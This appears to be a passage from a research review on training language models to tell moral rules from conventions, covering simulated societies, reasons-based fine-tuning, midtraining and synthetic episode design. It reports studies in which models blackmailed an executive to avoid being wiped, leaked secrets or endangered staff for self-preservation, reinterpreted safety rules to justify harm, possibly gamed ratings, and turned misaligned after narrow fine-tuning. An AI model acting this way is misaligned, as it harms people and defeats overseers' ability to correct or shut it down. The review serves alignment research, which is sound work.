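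These results do not show that silly rules teach anyone why an important rule matters. Breaking either taboo got the agents zapped, so the two taboos looked the same to them. Since groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, the other agents had probably learned only that eating certain berries brings punishment. If so, they would start eating the poison again once the taboo was lifted, which is convention-bound generalization. In social domain theory, the important rule was also prudential rather than moral, because the poison hurt only the agent that ate it. Telling a toddler to stay off the stairs is the same kind of rule.

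A language model doesn't need practice at aiming a beam, so the benefit for enforcement may not carry over to it. The stronger reason to keep conventions in training data is that models have to deal with them and tell them apart from rules that protect people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that a system could make without this ability. It might predict that dress codes vary as little between places as rules against dangerous driving. And if it couldn't follow every rule at once, it might comply less with all of them equally, when it should drop the silly ones first. A model trained only on moral rules would have no examples of rules that it may drop once the group does.

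### Training on simulated conversations

The simulated foragers learned from scratch, whereas a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining. Developers who train a model on interactions hope it will also learn what people convey to each other without stating it. One reason to simulate social life, according to the survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), is that people pass on and follow many norms implicitly.

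*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, which first appeared in 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. The researchers arranged 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid and asked them controversial questions. One agent drafted an answer and showed it to its neighbors, who each rated it and explained the rating in writing. The first agent then revised its answer. Three such societies, each running on a different OpenAI model, produced 169,000 training examples.

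Liu and colleagues used these to train a model with 7 billion parameters in three stages. In the first, the model saw several answers to the same question along with their ratings. Let *J* measure how unlikely the model finds an answer, and *r* be the answer's rating. For each answer *i* other than the best one, training tries to reduce the penalty

max(*J*(best) − *J*(*i*) + (*r*(best) − *r*(*i*)) × *M*, 0)

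where *M* is a constant that sets how strongly ratings count. Suppose *M* is 1 and the best answer has a rating of 7. An answer rated 6 incurs no penalty once its *J* is at least 1 higher than the best answer's, while an answer rated 2 needs a gap of 5. Only the ratings affect the size of this gap. If the neighbors gave a 2 both to an answer that encouraged cruelty and to one that was merely rude, the model would have to make the same gap for both, and nothing in the formula would show that one of them could get somebody hurt.

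The neighbors' feedback included written explanations as well as ratings, and the later training stages used the explanations. The model learned to write this feedback itself, and then to respond to a bad answer with feedback and a better answer.

| Test | Before this training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating out of 10, ordinary questions | 5.49 | 6.43 | 6.56 | 7.35 |
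| Human rating out of 10, with a bad answer added to the question | 2.52 | 6.27 | 6.59 | 8.23 |
| Choosing the moral action in short stories | 40% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Choosing the better response in a test of duties | 39% | 62% | 64% | 65% |

The large gain on questions with a bad answer added may not be due to the explanations, because the third stage trained the model to correct bad answers it had been shown, which is very similar to the task in this test. On the two tests of moral choices in the table, most of the improvement came from the first stage, where the model learned from ratings alone.

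None of the project's six tests separated moral rules from conventions. A model could do well on all the tests of values by learning which answers most people approve of. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation treats norms as fixed and may mostly reflect mainstream views. The simulation also had no victims, because its agents commented on answers about cruelty but were never cruel to one another. The data therefore had no equivalent of a toddler who bites his brother and hears him cry.

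Pang and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation*. Their model gets feedback in the form of consequences. It plays every character in a scene based on a user's request and simulates what would happen to them if it complied. The researchers then trained the model on the results so that it wouldn't have to run a simulation each time. In 875 ratings, users judged the trained 13-billion-parameter model to be better aligned with human values than GPT-4. But the simulated consequences are only as accurate as the model's own idea of how people react, and Rai and colleagues found that models expect more confrontation and less shame than people do.

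Much of the later work uses SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which language models play characters with goals, such as getting a good price in a negotiation. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that a language model had rated highly. The trained model achieved its characters' goals about as well as an agent based on GPT-4. It also became safer, although it had not been trained for safety. However, the rating model overestimated the trained agents' abilities, so they may have partly learned how to get high ratings.

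A rating for a whole conversation is also a crude signal, because a character can say something helpful in a negotiation that fails. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) describes how to reward each remark separately, on several dimensions. The resulting model scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goals in the hardest scenarios and 8.31 across all scenarios. This is progress in social skill, but a character can also get a good price for a car by lying about its brakes, so achieving a goal is a poor measure of moral understanding.

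Some projects from 2026 use more informative feedback. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* turns training tasks into conversations in which a teacher model comments in words on a student model's attempts. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* also uses verbal comments, while *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* uses outcomes that researchers can verify. Verbal comments could explain why an act is wrong, but there would be no occasion for this if the teacher only corrected mistakes in a task.

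The main results from Pang and colleagues and the two SOTOPIA projects do not include a test of whether a model can tell moral rules from conventional ones. A model could show all the improvements they report and still accept pushing as soon as a principal allowed it.

### What a sanction leaves out

The newcomer that gets no response and the forager that gets zapped both learn that the group disapproves of something, without learning why. This hardly matters for a rule about check marks, because the group's reaction is the only reason to follow it. But if a group stopped talking to a member who had insulted someone, the member wouldn't learn from the silence that the insult hurt, which is the most important fact.

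Even people respond better to punishment when words accompany it. *Punish and Voice* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to contribute to a common fund and, depending on the condition, could punish each other, send messages or do both. Punishment increased cooperation when people combined it with a message about the norm. Without a message, someone who loses money may not realize that there is a norm. But a message that everybody ought to contribute only states the rule, as the preschool teachers did when they told children what to do without saying why.

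Some kinds of feedback in these projects could teach a model more than others about pushing a child off a swing and wearing pajamas to a school that bans them.

| Feedback | After the push | After the pajamas | What a learner could tell from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to respond | Silence | Silence | Nothing |
| Rating | 1 out of 7 | 4 out of 7 | That the push is more serious |
| Outcome for the offender's goal | Gets the swing | Stays comfortable | Nothing about what is wrong |
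| Consequences for others | The other child falls and cries | Nobody is worse off | That only the push hurts somebody |
| Written reason | "You hurt her" | "We have a dress code" | Which reason people give for each rule |

A learner might overcome this limitation if it saw the same acts under different rules. Suppose a group's leader permits both insults and messages without check marks. If the members still refuse to talk to anyone who insults them but no longer care about check marks, a newcomer could infer that permission affects only the check mark rule. Neither Wynn and colleagues nor Köster and colleagues changed a rule in this way. Even a newcomer that drew the right inference might conclude only that this group never gives up its rule against insults, without connecting the rule to the person who was insulted.

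## Training on reasons rather than examples of behaviour

People's reactions to an act don't always show why it is wrong, but a developer can state the reason. In 2026, several teams tested whether teaching a model the reasons for good behavior makes it behave well in more situations than showing it only examples.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude handles a company's email and learns from it that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Claude. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave like this. It averaged the model's misconduct over three tests, in which the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame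 someone for a crime.

The researchers began with examples very close to the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had rejected the unethical option. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers used the same kind of dilemma but gave the assistant extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. The assistant still behaved well, but it more often weighed the ethics of the tempting option, which it had tended to ignore in the earlier answers. The researchers deleted the extra instructions before training. Training on the best of these sets brought misconduct down to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the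 difference.

In the most efficient set, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the user asked the AI for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants software to block more attacks without waiting for human approval. The approval rule dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a new limit, asks what went wrong in 2019 and points out that hospitals depend on the grid in a heat emergency.

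Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these conversations in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, into short sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and rewrite the message, for instance to remove background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
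5. Answer the message, under instructions that encourage answers in line with the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section, and rewrite the answer to fit that section better.

The finished set had 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), but it worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas with ethical reasoning.

| Extra training | Misconduct, average of three tests |
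|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct only, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' messages | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

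Skipping the fourth step made no clear difference, but skipping the sixth removed almost all the benefit. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. They may be right, but the rewriting could have improved both the advice and the explanation, and they don't report training a model on the rewritten advice without the explanations. The comparison between the two sets of dilemmas is better evidence that training on reasons helps, because the assistant behaved well in both.

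The model trained on the advice also misbehaved less than the models trained on dilemmas in a broader automated assessment, which included situations unlike the three tests. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

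### Reasons about people and reasons about rules

"It could destroy Kyle's marriage" and "company policy forbids it" are both reasons not to blackmail Kyle, but only the first would count as a moral justification in Turiel's interview. The extra instructions that worked best for the dilemmas encouraged both kinds of reason. The assistant was told to oppose deception and to give heavy weight to operating "within established societal rules and norms". If it found a rule unjust, it was to argue for changing the rule but leave the decision to humans. In one of the resulting answers, the assistant refuses to alter performance data because that would falsify records, and adds that a compliance email makes unauthorized changes grounds for termination. This second reason is much like the four-year-old's remark that noise was wrong because there was a rule.

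After training on the advice, Claude's reasoning in the blackmail test again mixed moral reasons with deference to authority. It called the threat manipulative and a violation of Kyle's privacy, then accepted being wiped because the company's leaders had approved this through a legitimate process. Anthropic wants Claude to defer to people about its own shutdown in this way. But the test can't show which reason kept Claude from blackmail, because blackmail both hurts Kyle and breaks the rules, so a model that cared only about legitimate authority would also pass.

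To separate the two reasons, a tester would need one case in which the company's leaders approve the blackmail and another in which they lift a harmless rule, such as one about how to format emails. The main comparisons between training on reasons and training on examples measure misconduct, or whether a value carries over to new subjects, and none includes such a pair of cases. A model could do very well on both measures and still treat the rule against blackmail as one that its employer may suspend.

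One of the training experiments by Kutasov and colleagues involves something like permission. They used reinforcement learning to train Claude to respond well to ordinary chats in which a user makes a harmful request. For some of the chats, they wrote more elaborate background instructions, including some that tried to describe a situation in which helping would be acceptable. They also gave the model tools it didn't need. Claude improved faster on the three misconduct tests with these changes. A model that has to refuse even when its instructions seem to permit harm is practicing authority independence. However, the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, and they didn't check how the model treated harmless rules.

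### Why examples can fall short

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect little from training on moral examples. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to sort everyday situations by moral foundation. It soon classified its training examples well but did much worse on new ones. The researchers then increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on new sentences approached 100% on a comparison task, which was to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. On the moral task, accuracy didn't improve at all for situations from Social Chemistry 101 and improved only slightly for a collection of chatbot conversations.

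Their explanation is that language models learn which words occur in similar surroundings, and so extend a judgment to texts with a similar meaning. But situations that are morally alike can have very little else in common. For example, the dataset gives the same label, disrespect for authority, to kicking a child out of his own birthday party and to hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother. A model that has learned the first case has no obvious way to infer the label of the second.

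But many people would call it unkind to throw a child out of his party, and wouldn't think of authority, so another possible explanation is that the labels are often debatable. If they are, even a perfect learner would disagree with some of them, and more data wouldn't help.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write a rule of thumb about a situation or give a verdict on it. Naming the moral foundation first made Mistral's rules of thumb more like human-written ones, raising an overlap score from 0.21 to 0.40 for Social Chemistry. Writing a rule of thumb before the verdict didn't reliably improve the verdict. Overlap with human verdicts doubled for Social Chemistry, from 0.23 to 0.46, but fell from 0.07 to 0.06 for the chatbot conversations.

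The Anthropic results are evidence against a strong version of this diagnosis. The conversations about users' problems worked at least as well as the practice dilemmas, even though the conversations resembled the blackmail test much less. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far more capable than BERT or Mistral-7B, and it may already have learned from pretraining what an employee tempted to cut corners has in common with an AI in the same position.

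Examples have another limitation, even if a model detects every moral similarity, because the same conduct can fit several reasons. To demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Somebody might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things or just the taste.

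Before the fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained each copy on machine-written documents about a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to a liking for America. They call this extra stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The two models then generalised the same cheese preferences differently. The first preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations had never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The two models should therefore disagree if they had to choose between a cheap Japanese car and an expensive American one.

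As with the size principle, more examples that fit both reasons wouldn't have favored either one. The documents made one reason more likely before the model was trained on the cheese conversations. The conversations also mattered, since models trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the value less. The conversations seem to have confirmed that the model was the kind of assistant the documents described.

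Nothing in the method favors good reasons over bad ones. It worked when the reason was affordability and when it was patriotism, and it would presumably also work with documents that give company policy as the reason to be honest. A model trained on those documents might be honest in every test but stop being honest if the company changed its policy.

### Bare rules, reasons and more detailed rules

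Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could reduce misconduct like Claude's. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single question and answer without tools, much simpler than the tests.

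| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a demanding comparison because those answers also show the model how to reason about the spec. Documents followed by answers without written-out reasoning still did better on both models. But the advantage may shrink with more data. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set to as many as 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B learned to avoid nearly all misconduct from reasoned answers alone. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by about a factor of ten.

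Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar project with Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents about its traits, then on synthetic chats in which it displayed them. They credit the chats with instilling the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in training. So good demonstrations can also generalize well, at least after a model has read about the traits.

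Li and colleagues tested the value of reasons most directly by writing three specs for the same five rules. The first stated only what each rule required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They then produced the same amount of training data from each spec and trained both Qwen models on it.

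Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |

Reasons were better than subrules at preventing this kind of excuse, especially in the older model. That makes sense, because it is hard to use a rule to justify harm when you know it exists to prevent harm. But subrules helped too, so the experiment doesn't show that only reasons work. A long list of subrules may also reveal their purpose, much as a driver could work out what speed limits are for by noticing that they are lowest near schools.

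Training on reasons might work less well for conventions than for moral rules. A dress code has a reason too, such as helping customers recognize staff, but the reason seldom settles the details. A model can't infer from it whether the shirts are green or blue. For rules of that kind, a model needs to know the details and who can change them.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that suits such rules. A model is trained to read whatever principles a company or community gives it, draft an answer, criticize the draft against each principle and revise it if necessary. A judge model compared the trained models' answers with those of ordinary models that had the principles in their instructions. On principles absent from the training, it preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model.

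A model with no other values would apply a cruel principle as carefully as a friendly one. Bell and colleagues therefore also gave their models explicitly harmful principles, and found that the models' existing safety training remained effective. Their method appears to preserve a model's refusals, but it doesn't teach the model the reasons for them.

### What else changes when a model learns a value

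A developer who teaches a model to care about harm would also like it to become fairer and more honest, but not rigid about manners. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured such side effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models on 49 of the values, one at a time, and then tested for all 66 using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

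Let *a* be how often the original model acts on some value, and *a*′ how often it does so after training on a different value. The effect is

The normalised change is (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the model now acts on the value more often, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it does so less often.

Suppose a model protects third parties in 40% of the scenarios that test this. If training on honesty raises the figure to 70%, the effect is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100%. If the figure drops to 20%, the effect is −0.2/0.4, or −0.5.

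The researchers wanted to predict, before training, how much training a model on one value would change another. The similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted this, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the models' internal activity as they applied each value predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.45, though the maximum possible for this kind of method was about 0.89. A designer therefore can't assume that training on fairness will strengthen kindness just because the two sound related.

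Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also used the models' internal activity to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups. The group they call integrity combines honesty with professional norms and codes of conduct, while care for third parties is in another group. Under social domain theory, honesty and professional etiquette would hardly belong together. The grouping comes from one model and the researchers chose the number of groups, but it suggests that training on a value like honesty could also affect how a model treats professional conventions. Nobody has tested this by lifting a convention after training.

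*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) gives an example of a value spreading desirably. Llama 3.1-8B was trained on a few thousand synthetic documents that encouraged compassion toward animals, and it also became more compassionate toward humans, whom the documents never mentioned. A control model trained on documents about urban density didn't show the same increase. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents correctly showed no concern for things that obviously can't feel. This is a useful test of whether a model extends a moral rule too far.

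But the documents oddly presented compassion for animals as something successful institutions practice because it brings efficiency and innovation, and deliberately avoided saying that the model ought to care about animals. Many cited invented findings from real universities, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh found such appeals to authority especially effective. A model that learns compassion this way can extend it to humans, but it might also drop it after reading that the same institutions had changed their policies.

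### Whether the values survive further training

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on the documents with one trained on about the same number of questions with compassionate answers. On their test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the other 40%. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million.

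The advantage also faded quickly. After 2,500 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both were about 52%. Commercial models go through far more training than that, so a value that a developer adds early could be gone by the time anyone uses the model.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success. Besides the advice, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories, which weren't about blackmail, could describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions. In one experiment, a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers then continued training four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. Three had already been trained on the constitutional documents, and they performed better than the fourth throughout.

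The kind of later training may explain part of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make a model less harmful, which pushes the model in the same direction as the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used ordinary examples unrelated to compassion. In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning did not reduce compassion the way these examples did. Neither team tested later training that rewards bad behavior, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

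They also found signs that the values weren't fully the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. Models trained on the documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Levy made a similar point about psychopaths, who might learn to report other people's moral views without sharing them.

Early training offers little protection against later training on harmful material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models with different pretraining, one of which had seen extra text about well-behaved AIs. The researchers fine-tuned all four on narrow sets of bad examples, such as poor medical advice or risky financial advice. Every model began to misbehave on unrelated questions, including the one that had seen the extra text.

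### When harmless breaches lead to harmful answers

Researchers call this spread from a narrow set of examples emergent misalignment. They first noticed it in 2025, when GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code, began suggesting violence to users who had asked about something else. Insecure code can hurt people, so a model might connect it with other kinds of harm. It would be more surprising if a model trained only to break conventions became harmful.

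*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) tested this with matters of taste. The training conversations asked open questions about subjects such as music and architecture, and the assistant answered with something most people dislike. None of the answers hurt or misled anyone. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of standard test questions on other subjects. Woodruff found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-32B. For comparison, Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, wrote in a comment on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* that harmless fine-tuning data can produce rates of 1% to 2%.

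Training on popular tastes led to notably fewer misaligned answers than training on unpopular ones. The two sets of answers differed mainly in how many people share the taste, so the models apparently generalised from saying things most people would disapprove of to doing harm. Explaining the tastes did not prevent this. Woodruff also tried longer answers in which the assistant gave mild preferences and said much more about them, and the unpopular preferences still led to misaligned answers.

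Under social domain theory, this would be a serious confusion. A child who hears that a friend likes ugly buildings doesn't conclude that the friend will poison somebody. But the model may still distinguish moral rules from conventions. Several researchers think that fine-tuning leads a model to imitate the sort of character who would give the training answers. In pretraining text, people who praise things that everyone hates may often be trying to provoke, and provocateurs also say harmful things. The model could then correctly classify bad taste as harmless and still answer as a provocateur would.

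*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* gives some support to this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 2,000 encyclopedia-style answers that were accurate and helpful but full of swear words. A grading model then rated the trained model's answers to the standard questions, and the author read the 75 rated worst. Only 10 were clearly malicious and two more were selfish. The rest mostly resembled what a person who swears a lot might say. Because these were the worst-rated answers, the overall rate of malicious ones must have been lower than 10 in 75.

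The grading model made the mistake that the moral/conventional task is meant to detect. Its instructions allowed profanity if the content was harmless, but it still marked answers down for swearing. It gave the lowest possible score to a reply that rudely asked a bored user what was boring them. If developers use a grader like this to select training data, they could teach a model that bad manners are as serious as harm. The same error could also inflate reported rates of misconduct for any model that has learned to be rude.

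Newer models may also be harder to corrupt. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured the change in eight kinds of bad behavior on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recent models. Qwen's low score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left large parts of that model unchanged. Gemma's score for deception was 0.43, far above its average. Models with the same overall score often misbehaved in very different ways, so a single rate of misconduct can't show whether a model has become cruel, dishonest or merely rude.

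A reader of Woodruff's study suggested an experiment that could help separate bad taste from bad character. On a forum for fans of doom metal, a slow and gloomy kind of heavy metal, praising music that most people can't stand is normal, and praising Taylor Swift might look like a provocation. If a model trained to praise doom metal there stayed harmless, but one trained to praise Taylor Swift there became harmful, the model would be responding to a breach of local custom rather than to the taste itself.

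## Designing synthetic interaction data, and testing what it teaches

None of the teams that trained models on examples or reasons built their data around cases where a harmful act is allowed, such as a push that the principal has permitted, or a harmless one is forbidden. Machine-written interactions could supply thousands of these cases and show how the people in them react. This is still a proposal, since nobody appears to have trained a language model on such data and then tested how permission affects its judgments.

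### The argument for separating harm from prohibition

The proposal depends on four premises:

1. In ordinary text, acts that hurt people are usually also against some rule. "Wrong because it hurts" and "wrong because a rule forbids it" therefore predict mostly the same verdicts.
2. The two readings predict different verdicts when an authority permits a harmful act.
3. If the people in a story still condemn the harmful act after an authority has permitted it, the story fits the first reading better than the second.
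4. A model trained on enough varied stories of this kind will adopt the reading that fits them and apply it to acts it has never met.

If all four are true, such stories should move a model from convention-bound toward principled generalization.

The first premise is truer of fine-tuning examples than of pretraining text, which includes novels, histories and court reports about cruelty that the law allowed. Pretraining therefore already gives a model many examples of both readings. The stories might change which reading the model relies on, but they wouldn't introduce a new idea. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because it is a prediction about how networks learn.

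### What three episodes are worth

Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to the harm reading and the rule reading. It is then given an ordinary episode in which a child breaks the rule against pushing, somebody gets hurt and a teacher objects. The episode is equally probable under both readings, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such episodes would leave the odds even.

In another episode, the principal has permitted pushing. A child falls, objects that it hurt, and the other children agree with her. Say that this has a probability of 0.9 on the harm reading and 0.2 on the rule reading, where it could still happen if the children had missed the announcement. (The numbers are only an illustration.) Each episode of this kind multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After three of them,

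odds for the harm reading = 1 × (0.9/0.2)³ = 4.5³ ≈ 91

The learner should now favor the harm reading by about 91 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the episodes are independent under each reading. If all three are the same story with the names changed, they provide little more evidence than one, and the odds stay near 4.5 to 1. The result also depends on the starting odds. A learner that began by favoring the rule reading 20 to 1 would favor the harm reading by less than 5 to 1 after three independent episodes.

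The calculation also leaves out all other interpretations of the episodes. A model that keeps all its old rules, even when an authority lifts them, would also expect people to object to the permitted push, so these episodes can't provide evidence against that interpretation. The learner would need an episode in which an authority drops a rule against something harmless and people stop objecting.

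Networks learn by adjusting their weights a little at a time, not by calculating odds, and research on grammar shows how far the result can differ from what the odds would give. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small networks to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network can follow either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one, because both are the same "does". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main one works. The training questions all fitted both rules, so any evidence for the correct rule came from other sentences that the networks only had to copy, some of which had a clause in the middle.

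All the networks learned the familiar questions perfectly, but without the helpful sentences, none of 50 runs learned the correct rule. When the copied sentences were a mixture, the runs that stabilized got either all or none of the new questions right, depending on the random seed. More varied sentence structures made networks more likely to commit to some rule instead of memorizing. Strong evidence for the harm reading might therefore produce several models that adopt it completely and one that doesn't adopt it at all, rather than models that are all 99% sure.

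The sum may still roughly predict which reading a model learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found that networks tended to learn the correct grammar when a Bayesian calculation favored it. It also found that networks trained on ambiguous sentences contained separate subnetworks for competing rules, and that some of these disappeared when the researchers added sentences that fitted only one rule.

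More data isn't enough if it lacks the right contrast. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) studied training sets in which two features always occurred together, so a model couldn't tell which one went with a new behavior. Closely matched examples that lacked both the behavior and one of the features resolved the ambiguity, while unrelated examples had much less effect or none. This suggests pairing each story about a permitted push that injures someone with a nearly identical story without the permission or the injury. The models also learned a habit that appeared only under a narrow condition, so there is a risk that a model might learn to object to permitted harm only in stories about schools.

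### Four kinds of episode

The most important kind of interaction is one in which someone causes harm that an authority has permitted. For example, a principal announces that pupils may push each other off the swings. Ana pushes Ben, who lands on his wrist. Ana points out that pushing is allowed now, and a friend answers that Ben still can't hold a pencil.

A second kind of episode shows a harmless act that breaks a rule. For example, a school bans green socks and Cal wears them. His teacher tells him to change, and his classmates think the rule is pointless but agree that he broke it. Without episodes like this, a model could learn that only harm matters and ignore every convention in force.

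Conventions also need to change during some of the stories. For example, a teacher sends a girl home on Friday to change out of her pajamas. The school drops its rule against pajamas on Monday, and the teacher says nothing when the girl wears them again. A boy who complains about it learns that the rule has changed.

Finally, breaking a convention can sometimes hurt people. Suppose pupils keep to the right on a crowded staircase, and a boy who runs up the left side knocks a girl down. The next term, the principal announces that pupils must keep to the left, and now someone who keeps to the right causes a collision. The announcement changes which act is wrong because it changes which act hurts people. A model that assumed breaking the "keep right" rule was harmless because the rule is a convention would misjudge both collisions.

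A model might still learn a shortcut from reactions, condemning whatever somebody complains about. A designer can prevent this by writing each scene in eight versions, one for every combination of harm or no harm, prohibition or permission, and complaint or no complaint.

| Does it hurt anyone? | Authority | Complaint? | Principled verdict | Following the current rule | Following complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
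| Yes | Forbids | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yes | Forbids | No | Wrong | Wrong | Fine |
| Yes | Permits | Yes | Wrong | Fine | Wrong |
| Yes | Permits | No | Wrong | Fine | Fine |
| No | Forbids | Yes | Wrong while the rule lasts | Wrong | Wrong |
| No | Forbids | No | Wrong while the rule lasts | Wrong | Fine |
| No | Permits | Yes | Fine | Fine | Wrong |
| No | Permits | No | Fine | Fine | Fine |

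A model that follows the current rule gives the wrong verdict only when an authority permits a harmful act. A model that follows complaints gives the wrong verdict in four of the eight versions, including when a victim is too frightened to speak. If the permitted acts used to be against the rules, the last two versions also expose a model that keeps applying the old rule. With 100 scenes, each written in ten settings and eight versions, the set would have 8,000 episodes.

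Work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, has used similar data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make one important quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse. They also made pairs whose differences shouldn't matter and labeled them as ties. Training on this data raised average accuracy on a standard test by up to 5.4%, and by more on its safety questions. The push with the principal's permission and the push without it would be a tie, because both are equally wrong.

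However, varying only one thing can backfire. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs of examples that people had edited to reverse the answer. Models trained on pairs with inserted words scored 79% on new pairs of that kind but only 55% on pairs that differed in a negation, where models trained on ordinary examples scored 69%. The models trained on insertions had apparently learned to ignore words that the edits never changed. If only permission changed between episodes, a model might similarly learn to ignore the injury. Joshi and He also found that including more kinds of edit improved performance on a different dataset.

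### Who reacts, and how

The reactions can follow the pattern Nucci and Turiel saw in preschools, where victims protested injuries and losses and adults enforced conventions. A witness may also repeat the victim's point.

The designer should make the reactions to harm and to broken conventions equally strong and equally long on average, departing from real life in this one respect. Otherwise a model could sort the episodes by how upset everyone is. The model that writes the episodes also needs instructions about how often people confront an offender, since Rai and colleagues found that models expect more confrontation than people do. Harmless habits should vary from one character to the next, because models easily copy habits that nobody enforces.

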